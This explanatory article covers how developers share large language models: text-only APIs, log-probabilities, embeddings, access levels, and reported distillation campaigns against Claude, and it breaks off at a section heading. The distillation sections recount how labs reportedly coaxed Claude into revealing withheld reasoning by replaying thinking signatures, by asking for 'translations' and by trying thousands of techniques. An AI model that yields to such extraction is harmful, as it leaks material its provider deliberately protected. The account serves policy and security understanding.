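# Ways of giving access to a large AI model: text-only interfaces, embeddings and model internals

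## What can be shared between releasing a model and withholding it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has this file can run, copy and alter the model. Some developers publish the weights, and the model is then called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own computers but may let outsiders' programs send requests to the model through an API (application programming interface). The developer decides what the API returns. It may return only text, or also some of the numbers that the model computed while producing the text. The developer can go further and let outsiders change those numbers.

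In October 2021, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published *Beyond "Release" vs. "Not Release"*, a short commentary by Girish Sastry on the choice between releasing a model and withholding it. Sastry worked at OpenAI and co-authored its 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3 and its 2022 notes on the risks of the image generator DALL·E 2. According to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, his last post before he became independent was on OpenAI's Policy Research team.

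The commentary was a reply to the Center's own report on foundation models. *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) defines these as models trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. The Center's report had put GPT-3 among the models "not released at all", while noting that a limited pool of people had API access. This put a model on which outside companies were building products in the same class as one that never left the laboratory. Sastry quoted the passage as an example of the either-or thinking he wanted to get past.

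He argued that there may be a large, little-explored range of designs between releasing a model and withholding it. Even a developer who wants to share only what a model can do has choices. OpenAI's API took in text and returned text, while the API of Cohere, a Canadian company, could also return embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The idea was that embeddings suit a wider range of uses than text generated from a prompt. Exposing more of a model's internals might therefore allow still more uses. Researchers with the raw weights could study, criticise and improve a model, and auditors could check claims about what it can and cannot do.

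Misuse and accidents do more damage as models become more capable. In 2021 an accident meant a model producing hate speech. Sastry anticipated code generators that leave subtle, exploitable holes in software, and models that deceive people when much is at stake. If such models arrived, he wrote, "exposing the guts of the model requires the user to be trusted". He also worried that giving people access to more of the internals may raise the risk of model theft, and a stolen model is free of the developer's limits.

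Sastry therefore proposed a research programme. He argued that access systems should have layers of trust, like role-based access control in computing, where a person's role determines what they may do. Approved auditors might get full access to the internals, bound by licences or professional norms, with red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) testing whether the arrangement works. Or researchers might study a model the way they study health records, by sending in an analysis job and getting back the result. He also suggested that, if models turn out to consist of separable "experts", a user could get access to only some of them.

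The commentary offers no measurements, and its claims about trust and theft depend on how the technology develops. Its remedies also weaken its own premise. A researcher whose code runs on the developer's machines can learn about the internals without holding the weights, and surely needs less trust than one who takes a copy away. The term "the guts" is too broad to capture this difference, since it covers everything from the complete weights to a single intermediate number. Working out which internals a developer might expose, and at what risk, requires a closer look at how the model turns the user's text into a reply.

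### From text to text

Suppose a user sends the words "So long and thanks for", the running example in *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a chapter of a standard textbook on language processing. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. An interface could return the list of tokens, or just the count, which matters to customers who pay by the token. Write access at this point is the ability to choose the text. Every user can choose some of the text but seldom all of it, because developers generally put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Large Language Models*). A user with text-only access may not see the system prompt and sees none of the model's computation.

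Next the model looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a learned table and adds a code for the token's position. The table entry for "thanks" is the same in every sentence. Returning these entries would reveal some of the model's weights, since the table is part of them. Write access would let a user submit vectors that match no token in the vocabulary and so can't be produced by typing text.

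The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more processing blocks. In each block, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and then a small network transforms the result and adds its output to the vector. The word "bank" always starts with the same vector from the table, but when it follows "pond" and "trees", its final vector reflects the waterside meaning. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next.

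An interface could return the activations for any token at any block. It could also condense them into one vector for the whole text, which is how a developer can produce an embedding like those Cohere sells. Write access would let users replace some activations partway through the computation and see what changes later, a basic technique in research on how models work inside.

After the last block, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an output matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, raw scores for each possible next token. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) write the whole model as softmax(W · g(p)), where p is the prompt, g is the computation that produces the last activation vector, and W is the output matrix. In Meta's LLaMA models, the vector has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers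 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000. An interface could return all the logits or only the highest few. OpenAI's API has also offered a form of write access called logit bias, which let users add a number between −100 and 100 to the scores of up to 300 chosen tokens.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Interfaces that expose this stage usually return the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities. Users can often also set a temperature, a number that every logit is divided by before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more probable, and one above 1 spreads probability more evenly across tokens.

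Finally, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 such rounds. A text-only interface returns the 300 tokens but not the probabilities used to draw them. Many services also filter the model's output, so the user may not receive the tokens exactly as they were drawn.

The model uses its weights in every one of these steps. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes the context and the activations but not the weights. Changing the weights requires further training on chosen examples, called fine-tuning, which affects every later request.

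### A model with four tokens

A model small enough to work out by hand can show how much an interface reveals at each stage. Suppose its vocabulary has four tokens, A to D, and its last activation vector, h, has two numbers. For some prompt, h = (1, 2). Each token's logit is the dot product of h and that token's row in the output matrix. C's row is (1, 1), so its logit is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.

| Token | Row of output matrix | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
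|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.66 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

A user with text-only access gets one letter per request, and about two times in three that letter is C. To estimate how likely D is, the user can repeat the request and count how often D appears. But D appears only about once in 83 tries, so estimating its probability to within a tenth of its value takes roughly 8,000 tries. If the developer has set the software to always pick the most likely token, repeating the request won't help. With an interface that returns probabilities, the user can get D's probability in one call.

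Log-probabilities reveal nearly as much as logits, because the softmax preserves the differences between the scores and loses only their common level. Here the log-probabilities are −2.42, −1.42, −0.42 and −4.42, which are the four logits, each minus 3.42.

The logits in turn reveal something about the weights. For any prompt, h is a pair of numbers (a, b), and the logits for A, B, C and D are a, b, a + b and −a. A user who collects all four logits for several prompts can work out that they depend on only two underlying numbers, a fact about the model's structure that the developer never meant to publish. Working out weights or structure from what an interface returns is called model extraction. Distillation is a cruder kind of copying that needs only text. Somebody trains a second model on the outputs of the first so that it acquires similar abilities. "Model stealing" can refer to either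 of these, or to the theft of the weight file itself. A richer interface makes extraction easier and may help with distillation, but it makes no difference to a thief who breaks into the developer's servers.

Write access works differently at each stage too. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of C from 0.66 to 0.87. A logit bias of −100 on C reduces its probability to almost zero, and B becomes the most likely at 0.71. Both settings act on scores that the model has already computed, so the user learns little about where the scores came from. If the user can edit h itself and changes its first number from 1 to −1, the logits become −1, 2, 1 and 1, and B leads with 0.56. This shows the user that increasing the first number raises the logits of A and C and lowers that of D. The user did not have to find a prompt that produces (−1, 2), and there may not be one.

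Some research also needs gradients, which measure how much an output would change if one of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. In the toy model, the gradient of C's logit with respect to h is (1, 1), which is C's row of the output matrix. An interface that returned this gradient would therefore reveal some of the model's weights.

Fine-tuning might change C's row from (1, 1) to (1, −1). C's logit for the same prompt then drops from 3 to −1, and B leads with 0.68. For this prompt, the effect looks much like that of editing h. But the edit to h lasts only for that request, while the new row applies to every prompt anyone sends to that copy of the model.

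The toy leaves out everything inside g, which is nearly all of a real model. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, the output matrix has 4,096 × 32,000 entries, or about 131 million. That is about 2 per cent of the weights, so a user who recovered the whole matrix would still lack the other 98 per cent.

### Names for degrees of access

Security testers have long classified access by how much of a system's internals they can see, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies their terms to AI models. With black-box access, a user can choose inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as activations or token probabilities, and how much the user can see varies. White-box access gives the user full access to the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune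 the model. By these definitions, an API that returns log-probabilities along with its text already gives a limited form of grey-box access. An embedding service is harder to classify because the vector comes from inside the model but is also the service's intended output.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which users can indirectly run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. They can still compute gradients, fine-tune the model and study its internal mechanisms. Sastry's remotely submitted analysis jobs could amount to this if the developer did not limit what the jobs could do. The category matters for Sastry's argument because it separates seeing and changing the internals from having a copy of them.

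Two other frameworks strongly influenced how people discuss a developer's options. The term "structured access" comes from Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford. In Shevlane (2022), *Structured Access*, it means a controlled, arm's-length interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. Some of the controls govern who may log in, for which purposes and how often. The others are meant to stop users from getting around those rules by modifying the system or building their own version of it.

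The definition depends on a distinction between a model as information and a model as a tool. A weight file provides both, since people can inspect, copy and share it, and can run it on the right computer. Through an API, people can use the tool in certain ways without getting the information. Shevlane doubts that a developer could get the same control by publishing a model with selected parts missing. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive replies and released it without the code that produces text, the final step in the path above. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it.

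Shevlane thought structured access could go beyond text-only access. An outside researcher might upload a tool that analyses the model's internals and receive the results, or an approved researcher might get deeper access after promising not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane described how much of the internals a developer can expose before an attacker could steal the model as an important question for further research. Sastry's commentary is similar, but their agreement should not count as two independent judgements, because Sastry thanked Shevlane for feedback on the commentary and both compare remote work on models to remote work on health data.

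The other framework is a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a paper that cites Sastry's commentary, sets out six levels:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system. DeepMind's Gopher was an example.
- Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, in four sizes over nine months.
- Hosted: people use the model through a website or chat window on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney.
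- Cloud-based or API: other programs can query the model, and the developer may add functions such as fine-tuning.
- Downloadable: the weights go out, while other parts, such as the training data, may stay behind.
- Fully open: everything is available for download, data and code included, as with GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI.

The scale is useful, though Solaiman acknowledges that it does not capture every detail of a release. Its main weakness is that it combines several separate questions on one line. Staged release is a timetable that a developer could apply to almost any other level. Hosted models, APIs and downloads can each be gated, meaning limited to selected people, or public, as Solaiman notes. Letting a few hundred approved researchers download a model exposes far more of it, to far fewer people, than letting anyone query it for text, and the developer cannot take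 the download back. Which of the two is "more open" depends on whether depth or breadth of access matters more. The scale also has no separate levels for activations, gradients and remote experiments, which fall somewhere between "API" and "downloadable", where Sastry wanted more designs.

In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues start from Sastry's point that release is not a binary decision and ask what a developer releases, to whom, when and how. They note that researchers can work on a model's weights without downloading them, under oversight in an environment the developer controls. More cautiously, the developer can run an evaluation on a researcher's behalf. This gives tighter control than an API, but the developer's staff have to do the work, and research that depends on trying one thing after another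 becomes impossible.

Who can use a model depends on money and skill as well as permission. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a component available and making it accessible to people who might want to use it. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published. Running the model on one's own hardware took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, at a cost of $200,000 or more, even at reduced numerical precision. Hosted access cost $5 per million input tokens. For a small university group, the paid API could well be more accessible than the weights, even though it exposes less of the model.

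A developer that provides a model through an API can later withdraw or restrict access by closing an account, narrowing what the model will do or no longer returning a particular kind of output. It cannot do this once others have downloaded the weights, and restricting who can download them does not stop recipients from passing them on. Delaying the release of the weights does not guarantee control of the timing either. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

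An API also gives users some things permanently. A provider can close an account to stop future requests, but it cannot take back replies that the user has already used to train another model. In the four-token example, a user who has saved the logits for a handful of prompts still knows that C's score is the sum of A's and B's.

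## Text in, text out: the OpenAI API

After a staged release turned up no significant misuse, OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. GPT-3 was far more capable, and OpenAI again had to decide how to release it, as the company later told a US telecommunications agency. It chose to sell access through an API with a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface, which it announced on 11 June 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). The model tried to continue the pattern in the prompt. Customers could show it what they wanted by including a few examples in the prompt, or train it further on their own data.

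OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the weights. First, selling access would help pay for its research and safety work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have benefited from the weights. Third, an API would make it easier to respond to misuse, since OpenAI could start with narrow access and adjust it later. Only the third is a safety argument for withholding the weights. The cost of running GPT-3 explains why a small business would prefer a hosted version, but OpenAI could have hosted the model and also released the weights.

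The API began as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how risky it was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It paid particular attention to how open-ended the application was, because a product that let anybody generate large amounts of text from any prompt was especially easy to misuse. Developers could make such a product safer by having a person check the output, limiting its length or restricting the topics. OpenAI said it would end access for uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). It also ran a programme for academics, which had tens of thousands of applicants and, at first, very few places.

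By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 (VentureBeat, *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*). The waiting list was still in place when Sastry's commentary appeared that October. OpenAI (2021) dropped it on 18 November, crediting progress with safeguards, including a free content filter, reviews of applications before launch, and monitoring. It banned some kinds of content altogether. Adult content was among them because OpenAI's system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still could not sign up (AIwire, *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released*, 2021).

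### What hosting lets the provider do

All of these controls depend on every request passing through the provider's computers. The provider can check the prompt before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user. It can also keep a log, limit how many requests an account may send, and close the account. Shevlane adds that a developer can control how people use a model without changing the model. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis can turn away customers who want it for that, instead of removing medical text from the training data.

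Hosting also lets the provider fix or withdraw a model for everyone at once. OpenAI's *Changelog*, its public record of API changes, lists examples of both from 2026. In March OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images, with no action needed from customers. In May it removed the image generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. The makers of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

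But the provider sees only the requests and has to guess their purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as real. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, to at least 25,000 users. The studio's system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion or role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts only after it discovered the scheme.

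Logging also has limits, because some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their data. These agreements give honest customers more privacy, but they also limit what the provider can learn about dishonest ones. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements as one way researchers tied to hostile states evaded its controls.

### What the user gives up

Unlike a user with a copy of the weights, an API customer depends on the provider to be able to run the same model next year. In 2026 OpenAI offered a model name, "chat-latest", that referred to whatever model ChatGPT was currently using, and OpenAI changed the model behind it several times between May and August. It recommended that businesses build their products on a specific model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a more stable option until OpenAI retires that model.

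Changes of this kind can be large. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent. The researchers found that part of the drop occurred because the June version less often followed instructions to reason step by step, but they could not see what OpenAI had done to cause this. Even a fixed version set to always pick the most likely token may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, because small rounding errors depend on what else the server is processing. Scientists may therefore be unable to repeat a published result, and nobody can tell whether the original experiment or the model is responsible.

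Refusals are similarly hard to interpret. When a request fails, the model may have declined it, or a separate filter may have blocked it. OpenAI has made the cause somewhat clearer to developers, who since June 2026 can request moderation scores for both the prompt and the reply and see blocked requests on a dashboard. A developer's customers see only what the developer passes on.

Users must also trust the provider about which model they are using. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40 per cent faster and that its weights had not changed. Customers could time the replies, but they could not inspect the weights. In a September report, Anthropic alleged that two Chinese competitors, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. The report says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000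 requests in one ten-day period. If this is true, people who thought they were testing or paying for one model were using another, and the text alone did not show it. Some of them had also sent confidential material, including live passwords, to a company they had never dealt with.

### Hidden reasoning

Until September 2024, users with text-only access received most of the text the model wrote. That month, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. The working is ordinary text, and customers paid for it at the same rate as the reply. OpenAI did not show it to them, though ChatGPT users got a summary.

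In its announcement of o1, OpenAI argued that raw reasoning could help it monitor its models, for instance for signs that a model was trying to manipulate the user. This required leaving the reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI did not want to train it to follow the company's content policies. It also did not want to show users the unfiltered text. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as another reason for hiding the reasoning, and conceded that doing so had disadvantages. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called the decision a step backwards, because a developer who runs a complicated prompt can no longer see how the model dealt with it.

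The monitoring argument is a good reason to leave the reasoning untrained, but a weaker reason to hide it from researchers or developers who know what unfiltered text may contain. The competitive reason applies to everyone, because the reasoning is excellent training material for a rival's model.

Google replaced the raw reasoning in its developer tools with summaries in May 2025, a month after OpenAI began offering summaries through its API. By September 2026, Anthropic's API returned a summary of Claude's reasoning together with a "thinking signature", a reference that the API uses in later calls to look up the full reasoning. Users can send the signature back so that Claude can continue from where it left off, but they are not supposed to be able to read the full reasoning.

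Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the signature from one session, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the signature back into the full reasoning. Another laboratory asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. A third tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. So a provider that wants to withhold part of a model's text has to keep the model from repeating it.

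### Why text is enough to copy from

These companies wanted the reasoning for distillation, which means training one model (the student) to copy another (the teacher). To distil a model through a text-only API, someone first writes or collects many prompts in the area of interest, such as programming tasks. They send the prompts to the teacher, save the replies and discard the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works. Finally, they fine-tune the student on the remaining prompts and replies, so that it becomes more likely to answer each prompt as the teacher did.

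For each token in a saved reply, the training software takes the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave that token and uses it as a penalty. It then adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the penalty. Enough saved replies can replace the teacher's log-probabilities, because how often each token appears in them reflects the probability the teacher gave it. If the teacher is the four-token model from earlier, about 66 of 100 replies to the same prompt will be C, 24 B, 9 A and 1 D. A student that begins by giving every token a probability of 0.25 has an average penalty of 1.39. The lowest average it can reach is about 0.89, which it reaches only by giving the four tokens the same probabilities as the teacher.

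In practice a distiller asks many different questions once or a few times each, rather than one question 100 times, and the student picks up patterns that they share. This is also why reasoning is so valuable. Three pages of working show the student a method it can use on the next problem, while an answer of "42" teaches it little. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer can then use reinforcement learning to adjust the student to earn higher grades.

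The student is a different model with some of the teacher's abilities. It may have a different size and structure, and its weights reveal nothing definite about the teacher's. It also has to be fairly capable to begin with, and it learns most about whatever the prompts covered. Still, a competitor can copy a good part of what makes a model commercially valuable without seeing its internals, which complicates Sastry's worry that exposing them raises the risk of theft.

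### The case against DeepSeek, and the cases since

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model against the terms of service. It became public in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

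Neither company published enough evidence for outsiders to check. *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), an assessment from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, calls it unlikely that DeepSeek stole any weights and suggests that analysts could look for traces of a teacher model in the student model's phrasing. Such traces are ambiguous, because the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and any model trained on web pages will absorb some of it. DeepSeek made this point itself in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. It told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though R1's underlying model might have picked up some of OpenAI's output from the web.

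The accusations of 2026 are much more detailed. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the companies allegedly bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. In September, Anthropic named seven companies, and the table gives the number of exchanges it attributed to each.

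| Company | Disclosed in February 2026 | Disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure; allegedly ran its own reseller through a shell company |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
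| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure; allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors |

The figures cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to who took the most per day. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* covered a June letter to two senators in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. Some of those exchanges are presumably included in the 151 million. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible reply, and used the results to train its Qwen models.

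Anthropic bases its attributions on its own logs, citing matching internet addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which pointed to named staff. In certain cases it also cites confirmation from other companies. A provider would have this sort of evidence if the accusations were true, but outsiders can't examine most of it. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, because it competes with these companies and argues that distillation at this scale shows the need for the chip export limits it has long supported. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student models improved. Anthropic says that fewer exchanges produced significant gains in its own experiments, but gives no measurements.

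Other Americans have backed the general charge. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were extracting capabilities by distillation. The White House made a similar accusation the next day in a memo, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accused six companies of taking billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

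The advisory has at least one serious flaw. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant the later versions of its models that DeepSeek published, but the stated dates cannot be right. The list is therefore unreliable as an account of how DeepSeek built R1, although this doesn't clear DeepSeek.

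Most responses to the accusations have come from outside the accused companies. None of the six immediately responded to Bloomberg's questions about the advisory, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson called it a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral and common practice that US companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the same newspaper, quoted Tian Feng, who called Anthropic's claims about Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The article identified Tian as a former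 dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which was on Anthropic's list three months later.

The ministry's charge of a double standard has some merit. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. US developers also took much of their training data without asking, as their critics complain in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics, which it defends as fair use. These examples are relevant to whether learning from another party's text without permission is theft, but not to whether Alibaba opened thousands of false accounts.

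### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Closing accounts one at a time does little against a reseller that can open new ones. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and has built classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning. It can also demand proof of identity. With the model Fable 5.1, it introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing the system prompt, tools or messages that preceded a piece of reasoning. Attackers make such changes to get Claude to reveal the reasoning, but developers also edit conversations for innocent reasons, such as correcting an earlier message.

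The security agencies recommend going further, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They say a provider that suspects distillation can limit the depth of the reasoning, vary its replies or make their style inconsistent. It can also send the suspect's requests to a less capable model without saying so. Once it has confirmed the abuse, it can secretly alter the replies.

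Secretly switching a distiller to a weaker model makes sense, because a distiller who knew would open another account. But a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would be better off banned, because they could then complain or go elsewhere instead of unknowingly paying full price for worse answers. The warning signs make such errors likely. They include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, both of which a busy company with automated software might show. Anthropic describes a distillation campaign as very many similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability, which also fits a researcher running a benchmark. If the provider secretly switched that researcher to a weaker model, its scores would be published under the wrong model's name.

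## Vectors instead of text: Cohere's embedding endpoint

Cohere, whose embeddings Sastry contrasted with OpenAI's text-only API, opened its platform to the general public in November 2021, a month after his commentary appeared. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the two-year-old Toronto company, had co-authored the paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. VentureBeat reported that Cohere, unlike some competitors, offered two types of English model. Generation models wrote text, and representation models returned embeddings for uses such as search and sentiment analysis.

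Generation cost between $0.0025 and $0.12 per 10,000 characters of prompt and reply combined, depending on model size. Representation cost $0.019 per 10,000 characters. Cohere trained its generation models on 200 gigabytes of filtered text and its representation models on 3 terabytes of unfiltered text. Filtering matters more for a model that writes, because it can repeat its training text. Cohere admitted in its documentation that its models produced toxic text five or six times in 1,000 when prompted about people, occupations and beliefs.

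OpenAI added its own embeddings endpoint in January 2022, ending the difference Sastry had pointed out about three months earlier. In February 2022, Cohere recommended embedding texts of under 128 tokens. It split longer texts into pieces and returned the average of their vectors.

The current version of the endpoint runs Embed 5, which Cohere released on 30 September 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Fast. A customer sends text, images or a mixture, up to 128,000 tokens at a time, and gets back one vector. SiliconANGLE's *Cohere releases Embed 4* (2025) put the same limit, in the previous version, at about 200 pages. Customers can adjust three things:

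- **Input type.** The customer says whether the text is a search query, a document to search, or material for classification or clustering, and Cohere optimises the vector for that purpose.
- **Length.** The vector can have between 256 and 2,048 numbers. Cohere trains the model to put the coarse meaning first and the finer detail later, so a short vector still works, with some loss of quality.
- **Compression.** Each number can be an ordinary decimal, an 8-bit integer or a single bit. At four bytes per decimal, 10 million vectors of full length take up 82 gigabytes. At one bit per number they take up 2.6.

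Cohere's *Embed 5* lists the Fast version at $0.08 per million tokens. Assuming four characters per token, the 2021 price was about $7.60 per million, roughly 95 times as much.

### How a text becomes one vector

An embedding model, or encoder, processes a text much as a text generator does. After the last block it has one vector per token, and a step called pooling turns these into one vector for the whole text. The simplest kind of pooling takes the average. If a three-token text ends up as (0.2, 0.8), (0.6, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.6), its embedding is (0.6, 0.8). Another kind keeps only the vector of a special token, which has collected information from all the others through attention. Cloudflare hosts an encoder that offers both kinds, but according to its documentation, *bge-base-en-v1.5*, their vectors are not compatible, even though the same model produces them.

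The developer must train the encoder to put similar texts close together, because pooling alone does not do this. The developer collects pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and trains the encoder on a batch of many pairs at once. For each question, the training software measures how similar the question's vector is to the vector of every passage in the batch. It divides the similarities by a temperature and applies the softmax, as if the passages were tokens in a vocabulary, to give each passage a probability. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the right passage's probability.

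Suppose the right passage has a similarity of 0.50 to the question, the wrong passage has 0.45, and the temperature is 0.05. The right passage then gets a probability of 0.73, and the penalty is 0.31. Training adjusts the weights to raise the first similarity and lower the second. Once they are 0.60 and 0.30, the probability is above 0.99 and the penalty is close to zero.

### Comparing vectors

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

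Cohere illustrates this with three phrases, "i love soup", "soup is my favorite" and "london is far away". Suppose their vectors had only two numbers each and were (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). All three have a length of 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. The similarity between the two soup phrases is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The similarity between the first soup phrase and the London phrase is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

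The same comparison can be used for search. If the query "what do people eat?" has the vector (1, 0), its similarities to the three phrases are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.8, so the search ranks the second soup phrase first and the London phrase last. A keyword search would have found nothing, because the query shares no words with any of the phrases. Many companies pass the best matches to a text generator, which uses them to write an answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

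To illustrate clustering, we can add a fourth phrase, "the london train is slow", at (−0.6, 0.8). Its similarity is 0.96 to the other London phrase and at most 0.28 to either soup phrase. A clustering program would find the two groups without being given their topics.

To train a classifier, the customer first labels some texts, for example marking the soup phrases "food" and the London phrases "travel". The classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. Here the weights 1 and 0 are enough, with a positive total meaning food and a negative total meaning travel. A new text at (0.28, 0.96) has a total of 0.28, so it counts as food. A classifier for full-length Embed 5 vectors has 2,048 weights and one constant. The customer can train it on an ordinary laptop, and Cohere sees neither the labels nor the classifier.

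### Not a window into the text generator

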